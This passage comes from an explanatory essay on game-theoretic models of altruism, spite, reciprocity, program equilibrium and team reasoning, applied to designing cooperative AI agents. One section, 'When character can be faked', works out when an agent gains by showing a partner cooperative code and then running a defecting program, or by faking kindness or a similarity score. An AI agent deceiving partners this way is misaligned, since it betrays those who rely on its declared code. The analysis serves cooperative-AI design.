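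When three agents all care about one another, the loop also changes how much weight each puts on the others. Let each put weight a on each of the other two agents' utilities. Writing S for the sum of all three utilities, A's equation is u_A = π_A + a·(S − u_A). Adding up the three agents' equations gives S = (π_A + π_B + π_C)/(1 − 2a). Putting this back into A's equation shows that A's utility is proportional to:

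π_A + [a/(1 − 2a)] · (π_A + π_B + π_C)

If a is 0.45, the fraction in brackets is 4.5. A then gives its own payoff a weight of 5.5 and B's a weight of 4.5, so the ratio of B's weight to A's is about 0.82. Without C, the ratio would be 0.45, and the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B would become a game of Chicken. Adding a mutual friend C, who makes no move and has no points at stake, raises the ratio above two thirds, which makes cooperating dominant. This is because C's happiness depends equally on both players, so A's concern for C gives it equal extra reason to care about its own points and B's.

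When concern is linear, the weights for any number of agents form a matrix J, with a row for each agent and a column for each agent it might care about. The solution is u = (I − J)⁻¹π, where I is the identity matrix. If repeated substitution converges, the solution equals π + Jπ + J²π + …, where π is the agents' own payoffs, Jπ comes from direct concern, J²π comes from concern through one intermediary, and so on.

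### When the equations have no sensible solution

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, give examples of three ways in which a system can fail.

A model in which each agent values the other's utility may have no solution. For example, if each of two agents has a utility equal to 1 plus the other's, each utility must be greater than the other, which is impossible.

The equations that define the agents' utilities may have more than one solution. Suppose that, for some pair of actions, each agent's utility is the square root of the other's. Then both utilities can be 0, or both can be 1. Ray and Vohra take this example from Vásquez and Weretka, who use interdependent utilities to model emotional contagion. It describes two people who love each other and could be either happy or miserable together. Their actions don't determine which, so the game has no definite utilities.

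The strangest case has exactly one solution. In an example that Ray and Vohra draw partly from David Pearce, each agent enjoys its own consumption x and puts weight 2 on the other's utility:

u₁ = x₁ + 2u₂

u₂ = x₂ + 2u₁

The solution is u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, and u₂ is the same with the subscripts 1 and 2 swapped. Both agents like consuming and each loves the other, yet more consumption by either lowers both utilities. Pearce pointed out that no plausible process leads to this solution. If the first agent consumes one unit less, its utility drops by 1. That lowers the other's utility by 2, which lowers the first's by a further 4, and so on without end, whereas in the solution both utilities rise.

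With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as x₁ and x₂, the formula gives each player −3 for mutual cooperation and −1 for mutual defection. Defecting is dominant, so two agents meant to love each other will defect. A designer could easily miss this, because a program that solves the simultaneous equations will return these numbers without an error message. Jamison avoids the problem by defining utility as the limit of a process in which players start from their own payoffs and keep updating on each other's utility. With weights of 2 the process never settles, so he rules the case out. A simple check is to run the same process in code and see whether it settles.

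A designer can also check some conditions in advance. *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans* (Pearce 2008), which dates from 1983, uses a condition that economists had developed for industries that consume one another's products. It requires the determinant of the matching part of I − J to be positive for every subgroup of agents. For two agents, this means that ab is below 1. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) uses *dominant diagonals*. In this setting, a system has a dominant diagonal if the agents' utilities can be rescaled so that the weights each agent puts on the others add up to less than 1.

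Checking the agents two at a time is not enough. If three agents put weight 0.5 on each other, every pair passes because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is below 1, but the denominator of a/(1 − 2a) is zero. With n agents and equal positive weights, each weight has to be below 1/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for a hundred agents. Weighted averages always pass if every agent keeps some weight on its own payoff.

If the utility functions are nonlinear, the model can lack a solution even when each agent gains less than one unit of utility from every unit the other gains. Heifetz and colleagues construct a two-agent example in which this happens for one pair of actions. The gain per unit approaches one as the two utilities rise, and a solution for that pair of actions would require each agent's utility to be slightly higher than the other's, which is impossible.

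### Why love and hate can both be efficient

When a system does have sensible solutions, the resulting game can have a surprising property. Ray and Vohra consider agents whose utility depends only on their own action and on the other agents' utilities. What another agent does matters to them only through how happy it makes that agent. They then impose three conditions:

- **Coherence.** For every combination of actions, the equations have exactly one solution. In addition, when utilities are very large in either direction, putting them through the equations must bring them closer to zero, which rules out explosions like Pearce's.
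- **Subcoherence.** The same holds for every smaller group of agents when the utilities of the rest are held fixed. With two agents this adds nothing.
- **Continuity.** A small change in one agent's utility never makes another's jump.

Under these conditions, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, whether the agents love one another, hate one another, or do some of each.

To see why this is true for two players, suppose some equilibrium were worse for both than another outcome. At the equilibrium, neither player gains by switching alone to the action it takes in the better outcome. Ray and Vohra first prove that such a switch would also bring no gain if the other player's utility were held fixed, because in a coherent system feedback can magnify the effect of a player's own choice on its utility but can't reverse it.

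The next step fixes both actions at those of the better outcome and starts from the equilibrium utilities. By the previous step, neither player's equation gives it more than it had in equilibrium. If the players love each other, any drop in one's utility lowers the other's, and both keep falling until they settle at a solution no higher than the equilibrium. But the better outcome is a higher solution for the same actions, so the equations would have two solutions, which contradicts coherence. If either player hates the other, the utilities need not fall together, so Ray and Vohra plot each player's utility against the other's and show that the two curves would have to cross twice. For three or more players, they use a longer argument that removes players step by step and relies on subcoherence.

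A story about Hatfield and McCoy, which Ray and Vohra credit to Bergstrom, illustrates the result for hate. The two men hate each other and enjoy whiskey, of which each can drink at most one unit. Suppose each puts a weight of −0.5 on the other's utility. In equilibrium both drink the full unit, and each has a utility of two thirds. If both cut down, the one who cuts down at least as much as the other ends up worse off, so they can't both gain. In Ray and Vohra's own version the weight is −2, which violates coherence. In the solution, each man's utility then falls as he drinks more, so both abstain and get 0, although each would get one third if both drank the full unit.

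### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't fit

Mutual defection is an equilibrium and is not Pareto optimal, so the Prisoner's Dilemma must break one of the conditions. It is less obvious that it can be written in this form at all, since Column's action takes points directly from Row. But because Column's utility is different in each cell, it is possible to write Row's utility as a function of Row's action and Column's utility. With the payoffs used here, one such pair of formulas is:

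- If Row cooperates, u₁ = 7.5 − 1.5·u₂.
- If Row defects, u₁ = 5 − 4·u₂.

With the same formulas for Column, these give the right numbers in all four cells. Mutual cooperation, for example, gives 7.5 − 1.5 × 3 = 3. But they make Row so envious that it loses 1.5 or 4 units for every unit Column gains. Each application of the equations therefore makes large utilities larger, which violates coherence.

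No other continuous formula works either. A cooperating Row would have to get 3 when Column's utility is 3. When Column's utility is 1, as in mutual defection, a cooperating Row must get no more than 1, because otherwise Row would gain by switching to cooperation. When Column's utility is far below zero, coherence requires Row's to be less extreme, and therefore higher. By continuity, the two must be equal somewhere between that point and 1. The same holds for Column by symmetry, so mutual cooperation has a second solution in which both players get 1 or less, but coherence allows only one solution.

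This obstacle disappears if an agent's utility can jump as the other's changes. Ray and Vohra write a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a coherent form, but a defector's utility falls steadily to 0 as the other player's rises to 3, then jumps to 3. It is hard to think of any feeling towards another person that works this way.

This greatly limits how useful the theorem is for AI. Most situations that worry designers involve direct effects. A car that blocks a lane delays the car behind it regardless of how either system feels about the other, and an agent that uses up shared computing time leaves less for everyone else. The theorem assumes there are no such effects, but they are what create social dilemmas. If we add mutual concern to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a = b = 0.1, the equations for utility have a sensible solution in every cell. Both players still defect and get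 about 1.1 each, when they could have had 3.3 each by cooperating.

Even where the theorem applies, concern may not produce the good outcome. Suppose each agent's utility is a term that depends only on its own action, plus a weight times the other's utility. Row can affect only its own term, so it maximizes that term, just as it would if it were selfish. Ray and Vohra don't claim that such games are common. One of their examples is a group of firms that affect each other only through profits, which become income that customers spend on every firm's products.

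### Acting on the other's happiness without solving the whole system

Ray and Vohra's players need utilities for every combination of actions, including many that will never occur. The *affective equilibrium* of Heifetz and colleagues requires less of agents. Each agent takes the others' levels of wellbeing as given and chooses its best action, and in equilibrium the resulting levels match the ones they assumed. An agent doesn't need to know whom the others care about or trace the effects of its choice through the network.

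They show that affective equilibria are Pareto optimal if utilities vary smoothly and mutual affection does not reinforce itself. The exact condition concerns any change in the agents' utilities away from a solution. For at least one agent whose utility changed, the equations must return a smaller change in the same direction or a change in the opposite direction. For two agents with linear concern, this again means that ab is below 1. Ray and Vohra's conditions are stricter in this case and require both a and b to lie between −1 and 1. The newer result therefore also covers a devoted Row with a = 2 and a mildly fond Column with b = 0.4, as well as a Row that loves a Column that hates it, with a = 2 and b = −2. But in the second case, repeated updating swings ever more widely around the solution and never reaches it, so a system that finds utilities by updating couldn't use that solution.

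When an affective equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the reduced form, each agent's choice stays best, to a first approximation, when the others change their actions slightly. Heifetz and colleagues call such choices *locally dominant*. In most games a player has to adjust to such changes, so purely affective interaction is a special case.

Earlier economists had found inefficiency even among people who love each other. Kenneth Arrow found it in gift-giving among more than two people, and Pearce found it among generations who share a cake. According to Heifetz and colleagues, the inefficiency arose because people's actions in both cases still affected others directly, through the rules of the game or through a limited supply.

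Their own example has two people who share one unit of a good and can't trade. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their share plus a weight times the other's utility. Suppose the first person has 80 per cent and both weights are 0.5. The first person would be happier with a smaller share, down to two thirds, because the second would benefit so much more from the extra consumption. Both would gain from the transfer, but neither can make it. The weights easily satisfy the condition on affection, but the result fails because one person's share limits the other's. AI agents that share a budget of money, energy or computing time limit each other in the same way.

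### Counting the same welfare twice

Pareto optimality in these results is defined over utilities, which include love and hate, so a bad outcome can count as efficient. Suppose a selfish Row plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a Column that puts a weight of 1/3 on its own payoff and −2/3 on Row's. Jamison calls players like Column Joneses, because they want to do better than their neighbours. Both players defect, and this outcome is Pareto optimal. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 3 points instead of 1, but it would lower Column's utility from −1/3 to −1, because Column minds Row's gain more than it values its own.

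Another problem is that adding up the utilities can count the same benefit twice. Row enjoys a meal, Column enjoys Row's enjoyment, and Row enjoys Column's enjoyment in turn. Bell and Keeney, whose objection Simon and colleagues discuss, argued that altruists should therefore value only what others get for themselves. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve for a consistent set of utilities directly, without following this endless sequence, much as one can solve for a Nash equilibrium without following every response to a response. This shows how to avoid an endless calculation, but not that the resulting utilities are the right thing to add up.

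Whether adding the agents' utilities together does harm depends on how evenly the agents care about each other. If two agents put the same weight a on each other's utility, the sum of their utilities is the sum of their payoffs divided by 1 − a, so for a fixed a, both sums rank outcomes the same way. However, a pair with a = 0.5 seems to have twice the welfare of a selfish pair with identical payoffs, so a system that maximised the sum of utilities could improve its score by making people care more about each other without increasing their payoffs.

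Uneven concern also changes the ranking. Let Row be selfish, and let Column's utility be the average of its own payoff and Row's utility. The sum of utilities is then 1.5 times Row's payoff plus 0.5 times Column's, so the selfish player's points count three times as much as the altruist's. Mutual cooperation gives a sum of 6. If Row defects while Column cooperates, Row's utility is 5 and Column's is 2.5, for a sum of 7.5. Because Column cares about Row, a planner that maximises this sum will prefer that Row exploit Column, even though the players get fewer points in total.

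A choice that everyone favours can also leave the group worse off overall. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* describes two parents who consider buying their child an expensive toy. The toy is worth 10 to the child and costs each parent 9. Each parent values the child's welfare as much as their own and gives no weight to the other parent's. Each therefore weighs the child's 10 against only their own 9 and sees a gain of 1. The child sees a gain of 10, so all three are in favour, but the family as a whole loses 8 because the toy costs the parents 18 in total.

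A planner that adds up payoffs avoids these mistakes, but it leaves out any pleasure people take in one another's happiness unless the designer counts that pleasure exactly once in the payoffs.

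## Making concern depend on who the other agent is

In almost every model so far, an agent puts the same weight on the other agent's interests whether that agent is generous or selfish, so a selfish Column can exploit a generous Row. A designer can prevent this by making Row's weight depend on Column's character or intentions. A designer can also leave out concern and let the agents read, or at least compare, each other's code.

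### Responding to character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each agent a coefficient a between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists, zero for selfish agents and negative for spiteful ones. Agent i's utility is own payoff + w · other's payoff, with:

w = (aᵢ + k·aⱼ) / (1 + k)

The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent's concern depends on the other's character. At k = 0 the model reduces to plain altruism. The weight w depends on the other agent's coefficient, not on the other agent's weight, so the two weights are not defined in terms of each other.

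Suppose that k = 1 and Row's coefficient is 0.8. The weight is then the average of the two coefficients, so both players put the same weight on each other:

| Column's coefficient | Weight each puts on the other | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Cooperation is dominant |
| 0 | 0.4 | Chicken |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | Prisoner's Dilemma: both defect |

A weight of 1/4 is enough for Row to cooperate with a known defector, so Row refuses only the spiteful Column. But cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight of 2/3. If Row expected the Column with a coefficient of zero to cooperate, Row would defect and take the 5 points. That Column puts a weight of 0.4 on Row because of Row's good character, so it isn't purely selfish either.

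Levine introduced k because plain altruism could not explain how people play the ultimatum game. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in four countries, pairs of players divided $10. In the last of ten rounds, 28 per cent of proposers demanded about $5 for themselves, 52 per cent about $6 and 20 per cent about $7 or more. Responders accepted every $5 demand, about 80 per cent of the $6 demands and 65 per cent of the highest ones. Levine treated the three groups of proposers as altruistic, normal and spiteful types, and assumed that responders came from the same population.

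For 65 per cent to accept a $7 demand, some normal responders must accept it and others refuse, so a normal responder must be indifferent between getting $3 while the proposer gets $7 and both getting nothing. With k = 0, this means that 3 + 7a = 0, so a = −3/7. For the same person as proposer, asking for $7 is worth 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = 3.71, and asking for $6 is worth 0.8 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = 3.43. Normal proposers should therefore have asked for $7, but they asked for $6.

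A positive k removes the contradiction. A $7 demand now shows that the proposer is spiteful, which lowers the responder's weight on that proposer, so even a mildly spiteful responder may refuse. Levine settled on k = 0.45, with coefficients of −0.9 for the spiteful type and −0.22 for the normal one. He took the altruists' coefficient, 0.29, from the last move of a different game, in which two players alternate, each choosing whether to take 80 per cent of a pot or pass and double it. He then used these numbers to predict the earlier moves of that game. Players' choices fell short of the best choice by an average of 1.5 cents a game in his model and 14.5 cents in a model with selfish players.

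Agents with these coefficients would rarely cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two altruists each put a weight of 0.29 on the other's payoff, which turns the game into Chicken, and in every other pair both players defect. A designer who wants steady cooperation needs agents much kinder than the people in Levine's model. The model may also overstate how spiteful people are. Nearly three quarters of its population have negative coefficients, whereas Stanley and colleagues found negative weights in about 27 per cent of their participants. Levine also mentions an experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which players could act spitefully but rarely did.

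A single number also leaves out much of an agent's character. We might describe someone as loyal to loyal people, which defines their character by how they respond to the characters of others, which are defined in the same way. *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2016) provides a framework for such types. An agent's type includes its observable characteristics and its personality, and its preferences can depend on the other agent's type as well as its own.

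Such definitions can be circular. Suppose that saints put a weight of 0.8 on everyone, egoists put no weight on anyone, and reciprocators put 0.8 on everyone except egoists. A modeller can define saints and egoists without mentioning anybody else's type, and then define reciprocators by how they treat those two. But if the only types are Reds, who care only about Reds, and Blues, who care only about Blues, the same description of how they treat one another fits both. Agents then need some visible mark to tell them apart. Gul and Pesendorfer define a canonical space of types and give a condition that determines which collections of types fit into it.

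The framework also distinguishes true generosity from strategic generosity, or instrumental cooperation. An egoist that can hide its type may cooperate to pass for a saint, and will stop once being seen as one no longer benefits it.

### Responding to intentions

People also react to what a particular act was meant to do, even when they know nothing about the person behind it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this with a small ultimatum game. The proposer could offer the responder 2 points out of 10, or make one alternative offer that varied between versions of the game. Responders rejected the offer of 2 at very different rates:

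| The proposer's alternative | Responders who rejected the offer of 2 |
|---|---|
| Offer 5 | 44% |
| Offer 8 | 27% |
| None (offer 2 again) | 18% |
| Offer 0 | 9% |

A responder who cares only about who gets what would treat all four cases alike, whether the motive is altruism, envy or a dislike of inequality.

Levine's model does better, because the responder infers something different about the proposer from the same offer when the alternatives change. When the proposer has no choice, the responder learns nothing from the offer and refuses if 2 + 8w is below zero, or w is below −1/4. With Levine's estimates, only the spiteful fifth of the population refuses, close to the observed 18 per cent. But a spiteful responder's w would be about −0.31 even towards a proposer with the highest possible coefficient, so the model predicts that at least 20 per cent will refuse in every version. Only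 9 per cent refused when the alternative was to offer nothing.

The same pattern holds for kindness. In an experiment by James Cox, which Sobel (2005) describes in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, one person received $10 and could send some of it to another. The second person received three times the amount sent and could send some back. In another version, the experimenters made the same transfers themselves. People returned more when another person had chosen to send them the money.

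Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, put intentions into a formula. Take what Row believes Column will do as given, and list the payoffs that Row could give Column. The *equitable payoff* is halfway between the highest and the lowest of these, leaving out options that are wasteful because another would make one player better off and neither worse off. Row's kindness is then:

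kindness = (payoff Row gives Column − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

The lowest payoff in the denominator includes wasteful options. If Row can't affect Column's payoff at all, its kindness is zero. Each player maximises:

u = own payoff + (other's kindness) · (1 + own kindness)

If the other is kind, being kind in return raises utility. If the other is unkind, being unkind does.

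In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Row expects Column to cooperate. Row can give Column 3 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 1.5, and Row's kindness is +1/2 if it cooperates and −1/2 if it defects. If Row expects Column to defect, it can give Column 5 or 1, and the kindness values are the same. When both players expect cooperation, Row's utility is 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75 if it cooperates and 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25 if it defects. Row defects because doing so adds 2 to its game payoff, while returning Column's kindness adds only 0.5 to its utility.

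If we divide all the payoffs by four, defecting gains only half a point, and mutual cooperation becomes what Rabin calls a *fairness equilibrium*. Mutual defection is one at any scale. Rabin deliberately made the model sensitive to stakes, because people are less willing to act fairly when they have to give up more to do so. A designer who borrows the formula has to choose the units carefully, because an agent that cooperates when payoffs are in dollars could defect when the same payoffs are in cents. To get cooperation with the payoffs in the original table, the designer would have to multiply the kindness term by at least four.

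With small payoffs, Rabin's players return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, as do players who dislike being ahead. The two models differ when Column can only cooperate. In Rabin's model, Column's kindness is then zero and Row defects whatever the size of the payoffs, whereas a Row that dislikes being ahead still cooperates. Falk and colleagues conclude from their experiment that people care about both intentions and the distribution of payoffs, which counts against models that include only one of the two. Rabin's responders would never refuse an offer that the proposer had to make, but 18 per cent of responders in the experiment did.

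Rabin's model requires *psychological games*, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed in 1989, because its players' utility depends on beliefs as well as actions. Rabin illustrates this with two people who want to spend the evening together, although Row prefers the opera and Column prefers the boxing. Suppose Row is sure that Column will go to the boxing. If Row also thinks that Column expects to meet Row there, Column's choice is not hostile, and Row goes to the boxing too. But if Row thinks that Column expects Row to be at the opera, Column seems to be spoiling the evening for both of them, and when the stakes are small, Row goes to the opera to spoil it in return. Row's preference between the two options reverses even though Column does the same thing in both cases, so a table of utilities for actions alone cannot represent it. In equilibrium all these beliefs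 must be correct, and mutual spite can be an equilibrium because each player correctly expects it from the other.

Rabin chose his formula because it captured plausible facts about people. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, asked instead what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for a variable weight to represent them. For each fixed strategy of Column's, Row ranks its own strategies, including random mixtures of them. Segal and Sobel assume that this ranking is continuous, and that mixing two strategies with the same third one never changes which of the two Row prefers. They also assume that if two strategies give Column the same payoff, Row prefers the one that gives Row more. A social choice theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that Row acts as if it maximised own payoff + w · Column's payoff, where w can differ across Column's strategies.

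Their next theorem shows that w is higher for the nicer of two strategies Column might play, as long as niceness changes steadily between them. It assumes that Row ranks Column's strategies by how nice they are, that Row favours Column more for playing a nicer strategy when the payoffs are equal, and that adding a duplicate of a strategy changes nothing. Niceness might mean the best payoff that Column's strategy leaves open to Row, or the worst. Cooperation is nicer on both measures, since it offers Row between 3 and 5 points, while defection offers between 0 and 1.

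The theorem fixes the order of the weights but not their sizes, and Row's behavior depends on the sizes. Three pairs of weights that all satisfy the theorem give different results. With a weight of 0.7 on a cooperator and 0.1 on a defector, Row cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, Row always defects. With 0.5 and 0.3, Row plays Chicken, defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector.

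Sobel acknowledges that models in which the weight depends on context usually have more equilibria than ordinary ones, some friendly and some hostile, so they rule out little behaviour unless the modeller restricts the weights. He calls their ability to fit some awkward experimental results "a tribute to their flexibility rather than actual support".

He also points out a problem with randomness. A plumber will come either in the morning or in the afternoon, and a homeowner can stay in for half the day or, less conveniently, for all of it. If the plumber tosses a coin to decide, the homeowner may take this as an attempt to make them miss each other, and may risk missing the plumber rather than stay in all day. If instead some plumbers always come in the morning and others always come in the afternoon, the homeowner faces the same odds but has no reason to be angry. Trained agents often choose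 at random from a learned distribution, so anyone building an agent that judges intentions has to decide which reading applies.

### Recognising code without caring

Two agents can also cooperate because each recognises the other, even if neither cares what happens to the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program and the programs can read each other before they act. The simplest cooperative solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace this solution to Tennenholtz's paper and several earlier ones.

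If both players submit this program to the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. This doesn't require goodwill. Two of Levine's most spiteful people, who put a weight of −0.9 on each other's payoff, would each give up $1 to make the other lose $1.12. They could still submit this program and cooperate, because they would value mutual cooperation at 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 and mutual defection at 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

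This approach works only if the programs match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with some code specific to its own causes. The systems would defect against each other because of differences irrelevant to the game. One remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. A simpler remedy is Oesterheld's ϵGroundedFairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ϵ. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the other program's move.

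When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another inside it, but every level has a chance ε of stopping. With ε at 1 per cent, the chain lasts 100 levels on average. The last level always cooperates, and each level above copies the one below it. An unconditional defector averages only 1.04 points against this program, because it gets 5 points 1 per cent of the time and 1 point otherwise. A program that defects only occasionally does no better than one that cooperates, because its simulation defects with the same probability. With the payoffs used here, this holds as long as ε is at most one third.

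Reading and running another agent's code requires a lot of access. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) let each agent see only a single number indicating how similar the two agents are. They proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code, and showed in experiments that agents can learn to cooperate this way with simple machine-learning methods.

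The outcome depends on how the number is calculated. Suppose each designer picks a threshold, and each agent cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, drawn separately for each agent, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Now let Row's designer lower its threshold by 0.1. The reported difference rises by 0.1, so Column cooperates 10 per cent less often. Row cooperates 20 per cent less often, because its reported difference has risen and its threshold has fallen. Row gains about 2 points whenever it defects on a cooperator and loses about 3 whenever Column stops cooperating. Row therefore gains roughly 0.4 points and loses roughly 0.3, so it benefits from the change and cooperation breaks down. If the report doubled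 the gap between the thresholds, Row would cooperate 30 per cent less often and Column 20 per cent less often. The gain and the loss would then be about equal, and an exact calculation shows that Row would end up slightly worse off. A similarity score can therefore support cooperation only if it responds strongly enough to small changes that make an agent more selfish.

Resemblance might matter even to agents that cannot respond to it. An agent facing a near-copy of itself could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. If the two choices match with probability r, an agent that reasons this way expects 3r from cooperating and 5 − 4r from defecting, so it cooperates when r is at least 5/7. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that *evidential decision theory* endorses this reasoning because it treats one's own choice as evidence about the other's. *Causal decision theory* rejects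 it because one's own choice doesn't cause the copy's. Program equilibrium avoids this dispute because a designer who changes a program does cause a change in how the other program responds to it.

### When character can be faked

The models ask for very different information about the other agent:

| Model | What Row has to know about Column |
|---|---|
| Levine | Its coefficient |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | Its type, which may include how it treats other types |
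| Rabin | What it does, what else it could have done, and what it expects Row to do |
| Segal and Sobel | Its strategy, and what that strategy offers Row |
| Exact-copy program | Its full code |
| ϵGroundedFairBot | A version of its program that Row can run |
| Similarity score | One number |

Character is the hardest of these to check, because an agent usually has to infer it from behaviour. In Levine's account of the pot-doubling game, passing on the first move is worth $0.49 even to a spiteful first player, while taking the money is worth $0.33, so passing early is not a sign of good character. His ultimatum game also has equilibria in which every type of proposer makes the same demand, either $7 or $8, so the responder can't infer the proposer's type from the demand.

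Row again has a coefficient of 0.8 and k = 1, but now some Columns are kind, like Row, and the rest are spiteful, with a coefficient of −0.4. If Row can tell them apart, it cooperates with the kind ones and defects against the spiteful ones. Otherwise it must choose the same action for all of them. Cooperating with a kind cooperator raises Row's utility by 0.4, and cooperating with a spiteful defector lowers it by 0.2, so Row cooperates with everyone if at least a third are kind. The spiteful Columns then earn 5 points against Row instead of the 1 they would get if Row could identify them, so spite will spread if agents imitate whoever earns the most.

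An agent can deceive models of intentions in a different way, by hiding the options it turned down. The experiment by Falk and colleagues suggests that if a proposer could have offered an equal split but convinced the responder that it had no choice, rejections might fall from 44 per cent to 18 per cent.

An agent that reads its partner's code does not have to infer anything from past behaviour, and simulating the code exposes a program that only promises to cooperate. But Row also needs to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Suppose Column shows Row a cooperative program and then runs one that defects, and Row fails to notice with probability q. Column gets 5 if the switch works and 1 if Row catches it, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is more than the 3 it would get from honest cooperation when q is above one half. The same calculation applies to an agent that imitates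 a kind character or manipulates a similarity score, provided that Row always recognises an honest partner. If Row sometimes mistakes honest partners for cheats, an honest Column averages less than 3, so cheating is the better choice even for some values of q below one half.

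## Having agents reason as a pair instead of weighing payoffs

Some failures to cooperate have nothing to do with a lack of concern. In the *Hi-Lo game*, Row and Column gain only if they make the same choice, and one match is better for both than the other:

| | Column plays Hi | Column plays Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In experiments almost everyone plays Hi, and it is hard to think of a good reason not to. But in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) point out that standard game theory can't explain this choice. Matching on either option is a Nash equilibrium. Hi is a best response for Row only if Row thinks Column will play Hi with a probability of at least one third, and the same is true for Column. Row's reason to expect Hi from Column would have to be that Column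 expects Hi from Row, but that expectation needs a reason too, and so on without end.

Theorists could add a rule that players pick the equilibrium that is best for everyone, as John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten did in 1988. According to *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011), Harsanyi and Selten did this reluctantly and acknowledged that the rule doesn't explain why Hi seems so plainly right.

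### Why more concern doesn't help

The two players get equal payoffs in every cell of the table, so averaging them with any weight λ leaves Row's utilities at 2, 1 and 0. Inequity aversion changes nothing either, because neither player is ever ahead or behind. In Rabin's model of intentions, Column is not unkind when it answers Lo with Lo, since Hi would have left both with nothing. Row has nothing to retaliate for and prefers 1 point to none. If each player wants the highest total, matching on Hi is worth 4 and matching on Lo is worth 2, which is the same game with every payoff doubled.

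To rule out Lo, a utility function would have to make Row prefer Hi even when Column plays Lo. Row would then rather both players get nothing than get 1 point each, and no ordinary kind of concern would produce that preference.

### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed *team reasoning*, in which Row asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what Column will do?" Row looks for the best combination of choices for the pair, then plays its own part in it.

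Natalie Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of team agency* (2007), write this out as an inference from explicit premises. In Hi-Lo, the premises are roughly that Row and Column form a group, that each identifies with it and wants what is best for it, and that both playing Hi is the single best combination. It follows that each should play Hi. Row can work out the best plan without predicting Column's choice, which avoids the endless chain of expectations.

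Bacharach distinguished two ways of departing from the selfish player of standard theory. A *payoff transformation* changes what an individual wants but not how they choose, while an *agency transformation* changes who chooses. His best argument that these differ was Hi-Lo, where two individuals who have each adopted the group's goal can still both end up choosing Lo. *Other-Regarding Preferences* (Khalil and Marciano, 2021) makes a related argument that dividing motives into concern for self and concern for others works for self-interest and altruism but fails for friendship and community, where the motive is a bond between self and other.

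In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether the pair cooperates depends on how it ranks outcomes. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6 points against 5 when one player defects and 2 when both do, so a pair that ranks by total will cooperate. If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, the total would be highest when exactly one player defects. Either player could be the defector, and team reasoning gives no answer when the best plans tie. Bacharach suggested that teams rank outcomes by whether they are better for everyone, which rules out only mutual defection here. Sugden's notion of mutual advantage selects mutual cooperation, because it is the only outcome in which both players get more than the 1 point each gets from mutual defection.

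### When does an agent adopt the "we" frame?

Nobody has settled how an agent comes to reason as "us" instead of "me". Bacharach treated the change as psychological, a switch in how a person frames the situation, like seeing an ambiguous drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit. An agent can't easily choose the frame on rational grounds, because the choice would have to be good for somebody, and the agent is still deciding whether that somebody is "me" or "us".

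A designer can build the frame into an agent, but must then specify what the agent should do if its partner may not share it. In Bacharach's version, Row does its part in whatever plan is best for the pair, given the probability that Column doesn't share the frame. If the pair ranks outcomes by total payoff, Row will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when Column is almost sure to defect, because cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 to 5. In Sugden's version, Row does its part only if it has reason to think that Column will do the same. This protects Row from exploitation, but Row must again predict what Column will do.

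### Kantian utility

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull kept the individual as the one who chooses but gave it a different test for its choices. In Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, an agent's utility is:

u = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here x is the agent's own choice, y is the other's, and π(x, x) is what the agent would get if the other made the same choice. The weight κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, is the agent's *degree of morality*. The name *Kantian* comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. In evolutionary models where agents tend to meet others of their own type, selection favours a positive κ. AI researchers have since trained language models on this utility.

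In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives Row:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 3κ |
| **Row defects** | 5 − 4κ | 1 |

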